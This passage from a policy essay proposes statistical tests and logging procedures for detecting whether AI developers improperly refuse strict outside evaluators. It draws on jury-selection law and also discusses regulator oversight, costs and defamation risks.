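Refusals on a single small team prove little about whether a developer is screening out strict evaluators. If two of six evaluators are strict and the developer refuses both, a random choice of two would have given the same result 6.7 percent of the time, because there are only 15 possible pairs.

Several small teams can provide better evidence. Suppose the developer refuses two people from each of three such teams, and five of the six people refused are strict. Of the 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 possible combinations of refusals, 25 include at least five strict people, so the chance is 0.7 percent, about as low as in the example with 30 evaluators. OpenAI's four outside assessors could combine their records in this way if they compared each person refused with the others nominated for the same team.

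American courts have used this kind of evidence in jury selection. Since *Batson v. Kentucky* in 1986, a lawyer whose strikes suggest racial bias has had to give a neutral reason, and the judge decides whether it is genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court overturned Curtis Flowers's murder conviction, partly because prosecutors had struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors they could have struck over his six trials. An arbitrator could similarly require better reasons from a developer with a suspicious record of objections. Critics of the jury rule say that lawyers can nearly always think of a neutral reason, and a developer's lawyers could do the same.

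Organisations could also pool their records across developers. If four developers accept an evaluator and one refuses, the refusal deserves a closer look, although that developer might have a conflict the others don't. The records should also show each developer separately, because pooled totals from four developers that refuse evaluators at random could hide a fifth that refuses only strict ones.

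### Refusals that never reach the log

An organisation that expects a refusal may not nominate the person. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people who probe AI models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An organisation that wants to stay welcome therefore has a reason not to nominate its most combative evaluator. The developer then has no refusals on its record, even though the prospect of refusal kept an evaluator out.

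The log can help reveal some of these cases if it lists every evaluator who was qualified and available, with the reason for leaving each one out. The same test can then be applied to the organisation's own choices. Suppose 30 evaluators were qualified and available, 10 of them strict, and the organisation left out six, at least five of them strict. Leaving out six at random would again produce such a result only 0.9 percent of the time. The organisation might have innocent reasons, such as strict evaluators being busy elsewhere, but it should have to explain them.

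Even this fuller log covers only people whom an evaluating organisation has hired. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also reports that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among those who evaluate AI's social effects, and no record of refusals would show what those left out might have found.

A confidential record with a regulator could reveal more than a public log. The developer and the organisation would each file the names, grounds and decisions, and individual evaluators could report that someone had asked them to withdraw. The regulator could run the test across every organisation that had worked with a developer and publish only the result. It could also compare the two sides' filings, which would make it harder for either to leave out an informal refusal.

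The regulator would need to protect the record from leaks and public records requests, or people would stop reporting honestly. Until a suitable regulator exists, several organisations could give their records to a university statistician under a confidentiality agreement. The statistician would have no power to demand missing entries, but could still find patterns that no single organisation could see.

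### What the procedure costs

Contested objections take time and money. Suppose each one costs $20,000 in fees for lawyers and the arbitrator, so the two in the invented case cost $40,000. If the evaluation takes six people four months, at $25,000 per person per month, it costs $600,000, and the disputes add about 7 percent. That seems a reasonable price for keeping E on the team, but it would be a poor use of money if the two people had been equally good and a replacement was ready.

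A formal accusation can also lead to a lawsuit. An evaluator might sue for defamation if a developer wrongly accused them of leaking, and a developer might sue an organisation for publishing its confidential reason for an objection. The contract can keep the proceedings private, limit what each side publishes and protect statements made in good faith. It can't prevent every lawsuit, particularly one by an evaluator who never agreed to its terms. Because of this risk, lawyers may advise developers to give vague reasons, which would make the log less useful.

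The evaluator's reputation may suffer even if the objection fails. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess frontier AI safety. In such a small field, an entry like "a biosecurity specialist refused in March" may identify someone as clearly as a name. Publishing the figures once a year, combined across several evaluations, would make identification less likely. The evaluator should also be able to publish a decision that clears them.

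These burdens are hard to justify for a short test of a released model if the evaluator sees nothing confidential. The developer has little to protect in such a test, so the contract can leave out the right to object.
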